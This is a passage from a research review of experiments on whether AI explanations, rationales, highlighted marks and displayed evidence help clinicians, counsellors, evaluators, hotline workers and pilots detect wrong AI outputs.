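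The studies also differed in how easily readers could check the explanations. The radiology cases came with a written description that often stated the main findings. If GPT-4's reasoning mentioned masses in the liver, the radiologist could confirm this by reading two lines of text, and then judge whether the diagnosis accounted for everything in the description. It is harder to confirm from a photograph that a rash has a typical colour or border. This suggests that a rationale is more useful when each step refers to something the reader can look up, although neither study varied this directly.

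The two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the rationale changed accuracy by −8.1 points in dermatology (interval −20.7 to +4.4) and by +7.2 points in radiology (interval +0.3 to +14.2). Both intervals are consistent with a small benefit. Neither study found that clinicians rejected more wrong diagnoses with a rationale than with little or no explanation.

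### True statements about a wrong diagnosis

An explanation can contain errors, and these don't always coincide with errors in the diagnosis. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied this earlier with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written rationale, and 20 with both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

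Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. The researchers then sorted the cases into four kinds.

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convincing | Confusing |
| AI wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

The names describe the expected effect on the reader. A poor explanation of a wrong finding is "revealing" because it exposes the error, while a good explanation of a wrong finding is "misleading" because everything the doctor checks in it turns out to be true. The justification in the loan example was misleading in this way.

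Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, doctors were less accurate with a rationale alone than with a heat map (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). Misleading rationales had the largest effect, making doctors 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. But in the confusing cases, where the AI's finding was right and its explanation was bad, doctors were 6.6 points more accurate with rationales than with heat maps, because mistakes in the text put them off less.

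The quality of a rationale therefore seems to have affected doctors less than the quality of a heat map. Doctors also preferred rationales, rated them more useful, and thought the AI that gave heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one that wrote rationales, although all four versions used the same classifier.

Combining the two explanations worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the finding, in the convincing and revealing cases. In those cases, doctors who saw both explanations were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw none, and 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only the rationale. A rationale often includes the finding's location in the lung, so doctors may have checked the two explanations against each other and noticed when the heat map highlighted a different place.

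A hospital can't count on this benefit, because nobody knows in advance whether an explanation matches the quality of the finding. When the two didn't match, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The combination also took longer, averaging 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 seconds without an explanation.

Heat maps may add little for experts who already have the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

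### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Radiologists have worked with a simpler kind of highlighting for decades. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist examines the image and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what mammogram readers do when computer-aided detection (CAD) software misses a cancer. They gave 20 readers from British screening centres 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The software had marked the right place in 10 of the 30 cancers, and had marked nothing or the wrong place in the other 20.

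The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, far fewer than Alberdi and colleagues expected. The software's mistakes could have misled the readers, or the cancers could have been unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers showed the same mammograms, without the software's marks, to 19 other readers. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the software had failed to mark correctly.

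The researchers designed the second study after seeing the first result, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups may have differed in skill. But 12 of the 20 readers who saw marks were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 who did not, so one might expect the readers who saw marks to do better.

The readers who saw marks may have relied on the software about as much as its past performance justified. They had all used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. In this experiment it missed two thirds, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that this would not be obvious. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by strategy rather than outcome, and by that standard the readers' mistake was smaller than the missed cancers suggest.

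Readers had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. The effect still occurred, perhaps because they did not have to record a decision first.

### Rare targets

Half of the cases in that experiment were cancers, but cancers are rare in real screening. People miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on CAD, readers miss an estimated 20–40% of cancers at the initial screening, and research with expert readers has identified rarity as one cause.

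Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested whether computer-aided detection (CAD) could reduce missed cancers in a mammogram search task. Participants missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but they missed a large proportion when it was wrong.

In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) tracked people's eyes during an artificial task modelled on breast screening. Earlier work, in which targets appeared in half of the images, had found that people were more likely to miss a target if the software had missed it too. The 2020 study found that this effect was even larger when targets were rare, but that it did not occur with an interactive version of the software. This suggests that the way the software presents its findings matters as well as their accuracy.

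*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared different times for showing the marks. In one condition, participants saw the marks from the start. In another, they searched the image and gave an answer, then saw the marks and could change it. Those who answered first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms, but they missed more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (11% compared with 6%). The earlier research on diagnostic suggestions also points to this trade-off, in which people who have already decided are harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

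Instructions, like software, can narrow a radiologist's search. Radiology Business' *‘Inattentional blindness’ may cause radiologists to miss obvious abnormalities in diagnostic images* describes an experiment in which radiologists read a scan that contained a breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. When the researchers asked them to report a broad range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes. Radiologists with a narrower task had missed them more often. Co-author Trafton Drew noted that developers often design algorithms to find one specific thing rather than everything in the image. A radiologist who adopts the same narrow target may stop looking for anything else.

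### How far a mark resembles a highlighted factor

A mark on a mammogram and a red "missed payment" on a loan officer's screen both draw attention to a small part of a case, and the reader may assume the rest is unimportant because it isn't highlighted. The screening experiments show that this can affect professional mammogram readers, and that it may be worse when what they are looking for is rare. If the low-prevalence effect extends to a model's wrong recommendations, it is another reason to expect loan officers to miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

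But a mark only points readers to an area, and they decide what the tissue shows. CAD software of the kind that Alberdi and colleagues studied doesn't recommend recalling the patient, so its marks aren't used to justify a decision, as the officer's red factors are used to justify a refusal. Highlighted factors could therefore be more persuasive than marks, but the screening experiments can't show whether they are.

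An unmarked cancer and an omitted factor are also different failures. The software leaves a cancer unmarked because it failed to detect it, so the omission is the error. But the applicant's savings are missing from the list even though the model found and counted them correctly.

Searching is also harder in an image than in a loan file. A small cancer can be anywhere in the breast and may look much like normal tissue, so a reader who pays less attention to unmarked areas can easily miss it. A loan file has a limited number of entries, and an officer who reads all of them will find the savings. But checking what the model points to is easier in an image, because a radiologist can immediately look at the tissue beneath a mark, whereas the officer has to open the bank statement to check "missed payment".

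## Studies of people at work

The clinicians in those experiments judged cases that researchers had prepared. People at work handle whatever cases arrive, often have other sources of information, and may use the same software for months. Three studies come closer to these conditions. They involve counsellors at an employment service, evaluators in a competition for social ventures, and workers on a child-welfare hotline.

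### College education as a warning sign

At a public employment service in the European Union, counsellors must assess each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. Wan and colleagues gave them a model that rated this risk as low, medium or high, and ran a field experiment from October 2019 to June 2020. The 79 counsellors at three randomly chosen job centres saw the rating, a risk score and an explanation. The 77 counsellors at three others saw only the rating and the score. Counsellors could change the rating, and recorded their confidence in the final assessment on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

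The explanation listed six features, which were selected according to the rating. A high rating came with the six that had raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. A counsellor looking at a high rating therefore saw nothing in the candidate's favour, unless they happened to regard one of the six features as a good sign.

The researchers looked for a feature of that kind in the data from the centres without explanations, using LASSO regression, which drops weak predictors. One regression left nine features that best predicted the model's rating, and another left nine that best predicted whether counsellors lowered, raised or kept that rating. Only age and college education appeared on both lists. Counsellors didn't consistently adjust ratings because of age. College education was their strongest reason for lowering a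 rating, but in the model it pointed towards long-term unemployment.

The researchers inferred what counsellors believed from what they did, and assumed that they all shared the belief. The comparison is still clear, because for each of 5,728 high ratings the researchers knew whether the six features included college education, or would have included it if the centre had shown explanations.

When the list didn't include college education, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without them. When it did, the difference grew by 10.4 points, to about 14. The next table, calculated from the published regression coefficients, separates the high ratings that counsellors kept from those they changed to medium or low. Each figure is the difference between centres with and without explanations.

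| Case | Accuracy (points) | Confidence (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| College education not listed, rating kept | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| College education not listed, rating changed | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| College education listed, rating kept | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| College education listed, rating changed | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the harm was in the ratings that counsellors changed, so the problem was mainly underreliance rather than overreliance. The ratings they kept may also have become less accurate, although the extra fall was not statistically significant on its own. If both falls are real, the explanation made counsellors worse at telling right ratings from wrong ones, and didn't just change how willing they were to object.

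Showing college education made counsellors more confident but no more accurate when they kept the rating, and less confident when they changed it. Wan and colleagues describe this effect on confidence as polarising, but the net drop for changed ratings was only 0.06 of a point.

### Was the counsellors' belief mistaken?

Counsellors were generally not good at overruling the model. In the centres without explanations, a high rating they changed was 43 points less likely to be right than one they kept when college education played no part in the rating. The gap was 16 points when an explanation would have listed college education as a factor. This suggests that the counsellors' belief that graduates find work had some value, or at least that they knew something useful about these candidates. In the centres with explanations, the gap for the same kind of case was about 27 points, so the counsellors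 had lost much of that advantage.

This result is some evidence against the idea that people catch errors by noticing a bad reason. Chacha Chen and colleagues had argued that knowing how a feature should affect the outcome can help a reader spot a faulty prediction. Here, counsellors saw a feature that seemed to push the prediction in the wrong direction, and their corrections got worse. Similarly, in the biographies study, highlighted gender words prompted overrides that were no more accurate. Readers can learn something about the model in general from a suspicious feature, but perhaps very little about whether a particular candidate will find a job.

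Wan and colleagues attribute the result to the salience effect described earlier, in which the disputed feature draws attention away from other relevant facts. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure attention. Counsellors could have read the whole file as carefully as ever, taken offence at how the model treated graduates, and trusted it less, which would produce the same pattern of accuracy. Recording which parts of the file counsellors opened would help separate the two accounts. So would leaving college education off the list for a random half of the graduates, since the model's rating would stay the same.

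### Six centres and 5,728 ratings

The number of ratings makes the result look more certain than it is. Wan and colleagues randomised centres rather than counsellors or candidates, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. A test based only on that choice cannot give a p-value below 0.05, but the published p-value is below 0.001. If counsellors at one of the three centres had always been poor at judging graduates, their mistakes could appear in the regression as an effect of the explanation.

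A difference in local job markets is a less likely cause. If more graduates near the three centres had stayed unemployed, the changed ratings would have been less accurate and the kept ratings more accurate, but the accuracy of both fell.

The trial also ran into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and final assessments of high-rated candidates were about 8 points more accurate in early 2020 than in late 2019. This is possibly because more people than usual stayed unemployed, which would have made high ratings right more often and counsellors' optimism wrong more often. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period of the pilot. They also accept that disagreement between a person and a model can improve decisions when the person has information the model lacks, but an employer can't tell in advance whether it will get that kind of disagreement.

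Counsellors received no feedback on whether their assessments were right, so in nine months of use they had no systematic way to learn that their changes to graduates' ratings were often mistakes. The list showed them that the model associates a degree with long-term unemployment, but gave no argument for the association that they could examine. Wan and colleagues suggest giving counsellors both feedback on their assessments and possible reasons for the association.

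### Rationales for rejecting a proposal

MIT Solve runs annual competitions for ventures that address social problems, and it must screen hundreds of applications. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals from a competition on health equity, making 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should go on to the next round. The evaluators worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation alone, or with its recommendation and a written rationale.

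*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, gives more detail. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria the proposal had failed. The evaluators were 72 experts, who were connected to MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 screeners from a wider community. Each evaluator was randomly assigned a form of help and a set of proposals. Any difference between evaluators who saw only the recommendation and those who also saw a rationale is therefore much easier to attribute to the rationale than in the employment study, where either everyone at a centre saw explanations or no one did.

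The paper's conclusions have changed between versions. The early version focused on evaluators' decisions. With either form of AI help, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on an objective criterion. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they had a rationale. This held for experts and non-experts alike.

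That pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory fairly well. Evaluators can look up a factual claim in the application, so the rationale adds little. They have no similar way to check whether an idea is original enough, so a well-written rationale can persuade them more easily.

The 2025 version also assessed the quality of the decisions. Evaluators did better with either form of AI than without it, but the rationale brought no improvement over the bare recommendation, even though people complied with it more. A newer version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that bare recommendations improved decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not". In both versions, the rationale added nothing useful to the recommendation, but the findings seem to differ on whether evaluators who read it still made better decisions than those with no AI.

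### Good proposals that evaluators turned down

Overall quality doesn't show which mistakes people made. In the newest version, rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject, which substantially increased the number of good proposals they turned down. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for these cases in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal that experts rated highly, evaluators who saw only the recommendation overruled it 80% of the time, while those who also saw a rationale overruled it 40% of the time.

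The rationale therefore halved the rate at which people caught wrongful rejections. The figures come from an interview, and there were only 48 proposals, so GPT-4 must have recommended rejecting only a small number of good ones. The exact percentages could depend heavily on a few proposals.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, says that rationales also reduced the opposite mistake of passing proposals that experts would have rejected. It reports that evaluators in both AI groups agreed with GPT-4's recommendations roughly 75% of the time, compared with 54% for evaluators who never saw them. If those figures are right, a manager who monitored only how often staff agreed with the software would have seen almost no difference between the two AI groups and would have missed the lost proposals.

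Passing a weak proposal at this stage adds reading time, but that is less serious than rejecting a good one, which probably gets no second look, because a later round can still remove the weak proposal. The 2025 version warns that rationales may lead evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, though it calls the evidence only suggestive.

A "good" proposal here is one that a panel of experts liked. According to Okoone, the panel had four members. Nobody knows which of the 48 ventures would have succeeded, and the experts could share a blind spot. The study therefore shows that rationales moved evaluators away from the experts' judgement in these cases, but not that they moved evaluators away from the truth. The employment study had an actual outcome for each person, but its design was much weaker for identifying what caused that outcome.

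### Clicking, reading and disagreeing

The researchers' explanation for the missed proposals, given in the newest version, is that rationales suppress useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In the 2025 version, they found that evaluators agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria, which suggests that the evaluators used coherence as a shortcut for judging quality. A language model can produce a coherent case against almost any early-stage proposal, because there is always something the applicants haven't yet shown.

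Mouse-tracking data in the early version are somewhat more encouraging. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. Lane and colleagues took this as early evidence of closer scrutiny, but recognised that people may click more because they already disagree and want material to support their decision. The experiment randomised who received rationales, not how much people clicked, so it can't show that making people engage more would make them catch more errors.

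### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Neither experiment included people who had no explanation but knew a great deal about the case from other sources. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a natural example. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether to investigate allegations of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, the workers have had a tool that estimates how likely a child is to be placed outside the home and how likely it is that someone will report a concern about the child again. The tool converted these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the highest score for any child in the case.

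If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen marked the case for "mandatory" investigation. Workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the live database queries made some counts and yes-or-no indicators wrongly come back as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with those workers saw. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers excluded cases in which workers had no choice, which left 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

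The workers paid at least some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but their choices matched the correct scores more closely afterward. They investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, up from 58% before the tool.

Workers also overrode the tool more often when it was wrong, which shows a modest ability to recognize its errors. They declined to investigate 34% of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 43% of those where the correct score would not have triggered that label. If each mistaken label counts as a wrong output, the error detection rate was 43%, at a time when rejecting a label meant going to a supervisor. Workers rejected somewhat fewer than 34% of the correct labels, since the 34% includes the mistaken ones.

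The difference was clearer when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. For cases that should have been mandatory, the investigation rate was about the same whatever the screen displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

For scores that were too high, the pattern was weak except at the top of the scale. The workers were better at catching scores that understated the danger than scores that overstated it. This may be sensible on a hotline, where a missed case can leave a child at risk, but the result doesn't carry over easily to errors such as wrongful loan refusals, which come from overestimating risk.

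A correct score is only what the model should have calculated, so matching it does not prove that a decision was right. The investigations offer some independent support. In the same 11–15 range, more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. But no such results exist for families that workers decided not to investigate.

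### What the workers knew that the score left out

The workers had listened to the caller, which the tool could not do. They also had direct access to the county's records on the family, including past child welfare involvement and criminal history. When the fault turned a history of earlier reports into a zero, the correct history was still in the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the result. They add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed and so knew how to interpret the raw records. It is an open question whether people who started the job afterwards would do as well.

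The employment counsellors had other information too, since most registrations took place in person. The main difference may be that a hotline worker could compare a family's history with the record and find a fact the score didn't reflect, while a counsellor who doubted the model's predictions for graduates had no document that could settle whether a particular graduate would find work.

De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, with no comparison group of workers who received correct scores for the same calls. The records also can't show that any worker recognised a score as wrong. Workers may have heard something alarming on the phone and decided to investigate without giving the score much thought. Families with long histories, whose scores the fault was most likely to lower, would probably have worried an experienced worker anyway. Such independent judgement protects children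 just as well as deliberate checking, but because workers may have relied on it, the study is clearer support for giving people other evidence than for giving them a better way to examine the score.

Even so, the hotline shows that people can sometimes oversee algorithms, although Green's survey of oversight policies might suggest that they can't at all. The hotline workers were trained and making real decisions, and no researcher had planted the errors. An ethics board would probably not have allowed an experiment that gave them false scores.

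The workers succeeded with individual cases but did not find the fault itself. The tool displayed only a score, without an explanation or the input values. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown those values. But they also warn that workers might then have trusted the tidy summary and stopped opening the original records. In that case they would probably have missed more of the children whose scores were too low.

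What the screen displayed would partly determine which of these happened. A list of the features that raised the predicted risk most, like the one the employment counsellors saw, would not have helped workers catch this fault. A false zero usually lowers the predicted risk, so neither the zero nor the history it replaced would have appeared on the list. A full list of inputs would have included an entry such as "previous reports: 0", and a worker with the family's record open could have seen that it was false.

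## Trials of designs meant to expose errors

The hotline workers saw a score before they decided, but not the inputs behind it. A designer can change when the software shows its output and what information it adds to what the person already knows. Researchers have tested such changes since the 1990s.

### Comments on a person's own solution

A critiquing system lets the person do the work and comments only when a step looks wrong. An early example comes from hospital laboratories, which check patients' blood for antibodies that could make a transfusion dangerous. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with test cells that carry known antigens (the molecules antibodies attach to) and rules out antibodies one at a time, based on which cells react.

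*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues) is a pilot study from the 1990s that the journal put online in 2020. It tested two kinds of software for this task with 32 certified technologists. One completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other monitored technologists as they did the analysis themselves and criticised their work. Technologists made 29% more errors with the software that completed parts of the analysis.

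In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), Guerlain and colleagues compared a critiquing system with no software. Across four cases, technologists who used the system reached significantly fewer wrong diagnoses (p < 0.000005). The case most relevant to error detection is the one the system was not fully competent to handle, and for that case the researchers reported only a trend towards better results. The study is therefore strong evidence that a competent critiquing system helps, but weak evidence about what happens when the system is not fully competent.

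A critic flags a step for the technologist to recheck, and the technologist can use the test results at hand to decide whether it was wrong. It saves little work, because the person still has to do the whole analysis. It also gives no warning when the person and the software make the same mistake, and people may take the lack of a warning as reassurance, as they seemed to do in the prescribing experiment.

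### Pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when the computer suggests a solution first. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. All the pilots could sketch a route on a map and have the computer work out the route's fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as the case opened.

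The software treated weather forecasts as certain, and one flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, exposed this weakness. The software suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged, although a western route was safer.

| Design | Chose the poor eastern route (of 10) | Worked out routes in more than one direction (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 | 5 |
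| Sketching, with routes on request | 3 | 3 |
| Sketching, with an automatic suggestion | 4 | 9 |

The difference between one pilot and four could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.30 by Fisher's exact test). More surprisingly, the pilots who received a suggestion explored more alternatives than the others (last column). Several worked out a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected it. They then accepted the computer's route by default, without giving the same thought to the uncertain weather around it. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

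These pilots checked the recommendation, but they checked the alternative harder, so a design that only makes people look at more options wouldn't fix the imbalance. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith and colleagues, 1997) reports on 27 flight dispatchers as well as 30 pilots. It concludes that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions.

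Pilots who could only sketch did worse when the computer's advice was good. In another case, strong headwinds made it slower to fly south of a storm than north of it. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch went south anyway, using about 3% more fuel and arriving about 8 minutes later. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the map of winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

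### A first judgement before the advice

Requiring people to answer before they see the system's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, the psychological term for interrupting quick, habitual thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one, participants decided first and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

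These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. On average, the benefit was larger for participants who enjoy effortful thinking, so a bank that used these designs might help its most careful officers more than the ones who accept all the advice.

Cognitive forcing makes people use the information they already have about a case, without adding any. It takes extra time on every case, including the many where the system is right. Suppose a first judgement takes a loan officer 5 minutes, and requiring one raises the number of errors caught in 100 applications from 3 to 6. The requirement adds 500 minutes of work, or nearly 3 hours for each additional error caught. That could be worthwhile for a mortgage, but probably not for a €10 phone contract.

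Deciding first won't reveal the failed transfer to an officer who has no other way to discover it. The officer may also become attached to a wrong first answer, as people apparently did in the mammogram task when they answered before seeing the software's marks.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller, who described the adviser Bluster, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The software may help filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not necessarily recommend any. The person chooses a hypothesis to explore, such as "this applicant will default", and the software shows the evidence for and against it. The person can then explore another.

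Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio introduced earlier:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(fact if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 30% of borrowers who default have a missed payment on file, compared with 10% of those who repay. The weight of the missed payment is log 3, or about +1.10. If 20% of those who default have savings like the applicant's, compared with 50% of those who repay, the weight of the savings is log 0.4, or about −0.92. The weights can be added if missed payments and savings are independent within each group. The total of 0.18 multiplies the odds of default by 1.2, which raises a starting risk of 20% to about 23%. An officer would see that the savings nearly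 cancel out the missed payment.

In experiments by Le and colleagues, participants made more accurate decisions with this design than with a recommendation, or with an explanation but no recommendation. They also relied on the AI less. Underreliance was slightly higher than in the group that saw recommendations, which makes sense because people can't copy a right answer they aren't shown.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that showing people evidence for and against each option did not improve their decisions, and that everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer. Many participants looked at the evidence only superficially, and their comments suggested that they were still leaving some of the thinking to the AI. Removing the AI's recommendation evidently doesn't guarantee that people will weigh the evidence they get instead.

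It is hard to say which result is more typical, because the experiments used different systems and Miller, who proposed the framework, worked on the favourable study. The critical study does not reject the idea and suggests testing it with better systems, in specific fields and with higher stakes.

The design gives readers the contrary evidence that a justification leaves out. But if the evidence comes only from the model's inputs, it will contain any errors in those inputs. In the loan example, the missed payment would still count as evidence for default, with a precise weight, and nothing on the screen would show that the bank had caused it.

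### Arguments for and against one answer

A milder change keeps the system's answer but adds the case against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared this with the explanations that language models now give people. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about such a problem but mostly couldn't solve it.

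Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace, similar to what commercial chatbots display
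- the answer with a justification by another model, DeepSeek-V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer with arguments by DeepSeek-V3 both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so overall accuracy is the average of that share and the error detection rate. The error detection rate is therefore twice the overall accuracy minus the share of right answers accepted. For arguments on both sides, this is 2 × 60.4 − 67.7 = 53.1%.

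| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 47% | 53.8% |
| One-sided justification | 75.0% | 42% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 48% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 45% | 60.4% |

In the trial by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full trace were exactly as accurate as people who read arguments on both sides. The standard signal detection formula gives a sensitivity of 0.58 for the trace, 0.54 for both sides and 0.19 for the answer alone. The main difference was that people who read both sides objected more readily, rejecting about 8 more of every 100 wrong answers and 8 more of every 100 right ones than people who read the trace. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people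 tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and justifications merely persuaded them, but these results don't support such a clear division.

That trade-off looks fair when half of the answers are wrong. If only 10% were wrong, as in the bank example, people shown both sides instead of the trace would reject nine more right answers for each additional error they caught.

The results for the summaries also contradict the claim. People who read them accepted slightly more right answers and rejected slightly more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Even the one-sided justification did more than persuade people, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5. Palod and colleagues say that justifications and traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but in their results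 this share was highest for the answer alone (47.3%) and lower for the justification (43.9%) and the trace (41.9%).

The sample is too small to settle any of this, with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition. Showing both sides has an advantage of 6 points over showing the answer alone (rough 95% interval −7 to +20) and 11.5 points over showing the justification (−2 to +25). The true uncertainty is probably greater because each person contributed several judgements. The results include no significance tests.

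The idea may still be right. The one-sided justification had the lowest error detection rate and the two-sided arguments had the highest, which fits the theory of selective evidence. An earlier experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024) also supports it. When 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims, explanations of why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced overreliance compared with a one-sided explanation. But they did not significantly outperform showing people search results.

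One reason may be that a language model can argue against any answer. For a calculus problem that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but didn't point to one in the solution. A reader who can't do calculus learns very little from such a list, because it would fit a right answer about as well as a wrong one. An objection becomes useful when it names a particular line the reader can look at.

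Arguments on both sides also take longer to read, at up to 250 words each, and they may make people who know the subject less accurate. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately were right about the AI 80% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 61.5% of the time when they read both sides. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time did better with both sides (64.0%) than with the answer alone (47.4%). These groups are even smaller, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

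Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the trace, which DeepSeek-R1 had produced while working out the answer, in only 56.5% of cases.

### Documents beside the explanation

A system can show people the sources behind its answer instead of giving them more argument. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with a language model's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents that the model had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and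 a certainty score. For each claim, participants chose to use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the model's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can also see the evidence. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what effect the documents had. Also, some people who chose to do more research may have been unsure without having caught an error.

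The last column of the table is worrying because people who received a written explanation were much less likely to open all the documents. This did no measurable harm in this experiment, perhaps because most of them still opened at least one, but De-Arteaga and colleagues feared the same behaviour on the child-welfare hotline.

Other experiments compare evidence with explanations more directly. In the wildlife experiment described earlier, people caught about twice as many errors when shown three relevant paragraphs as when shown a justification. Jain and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too much on an AI's explanations, labels and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

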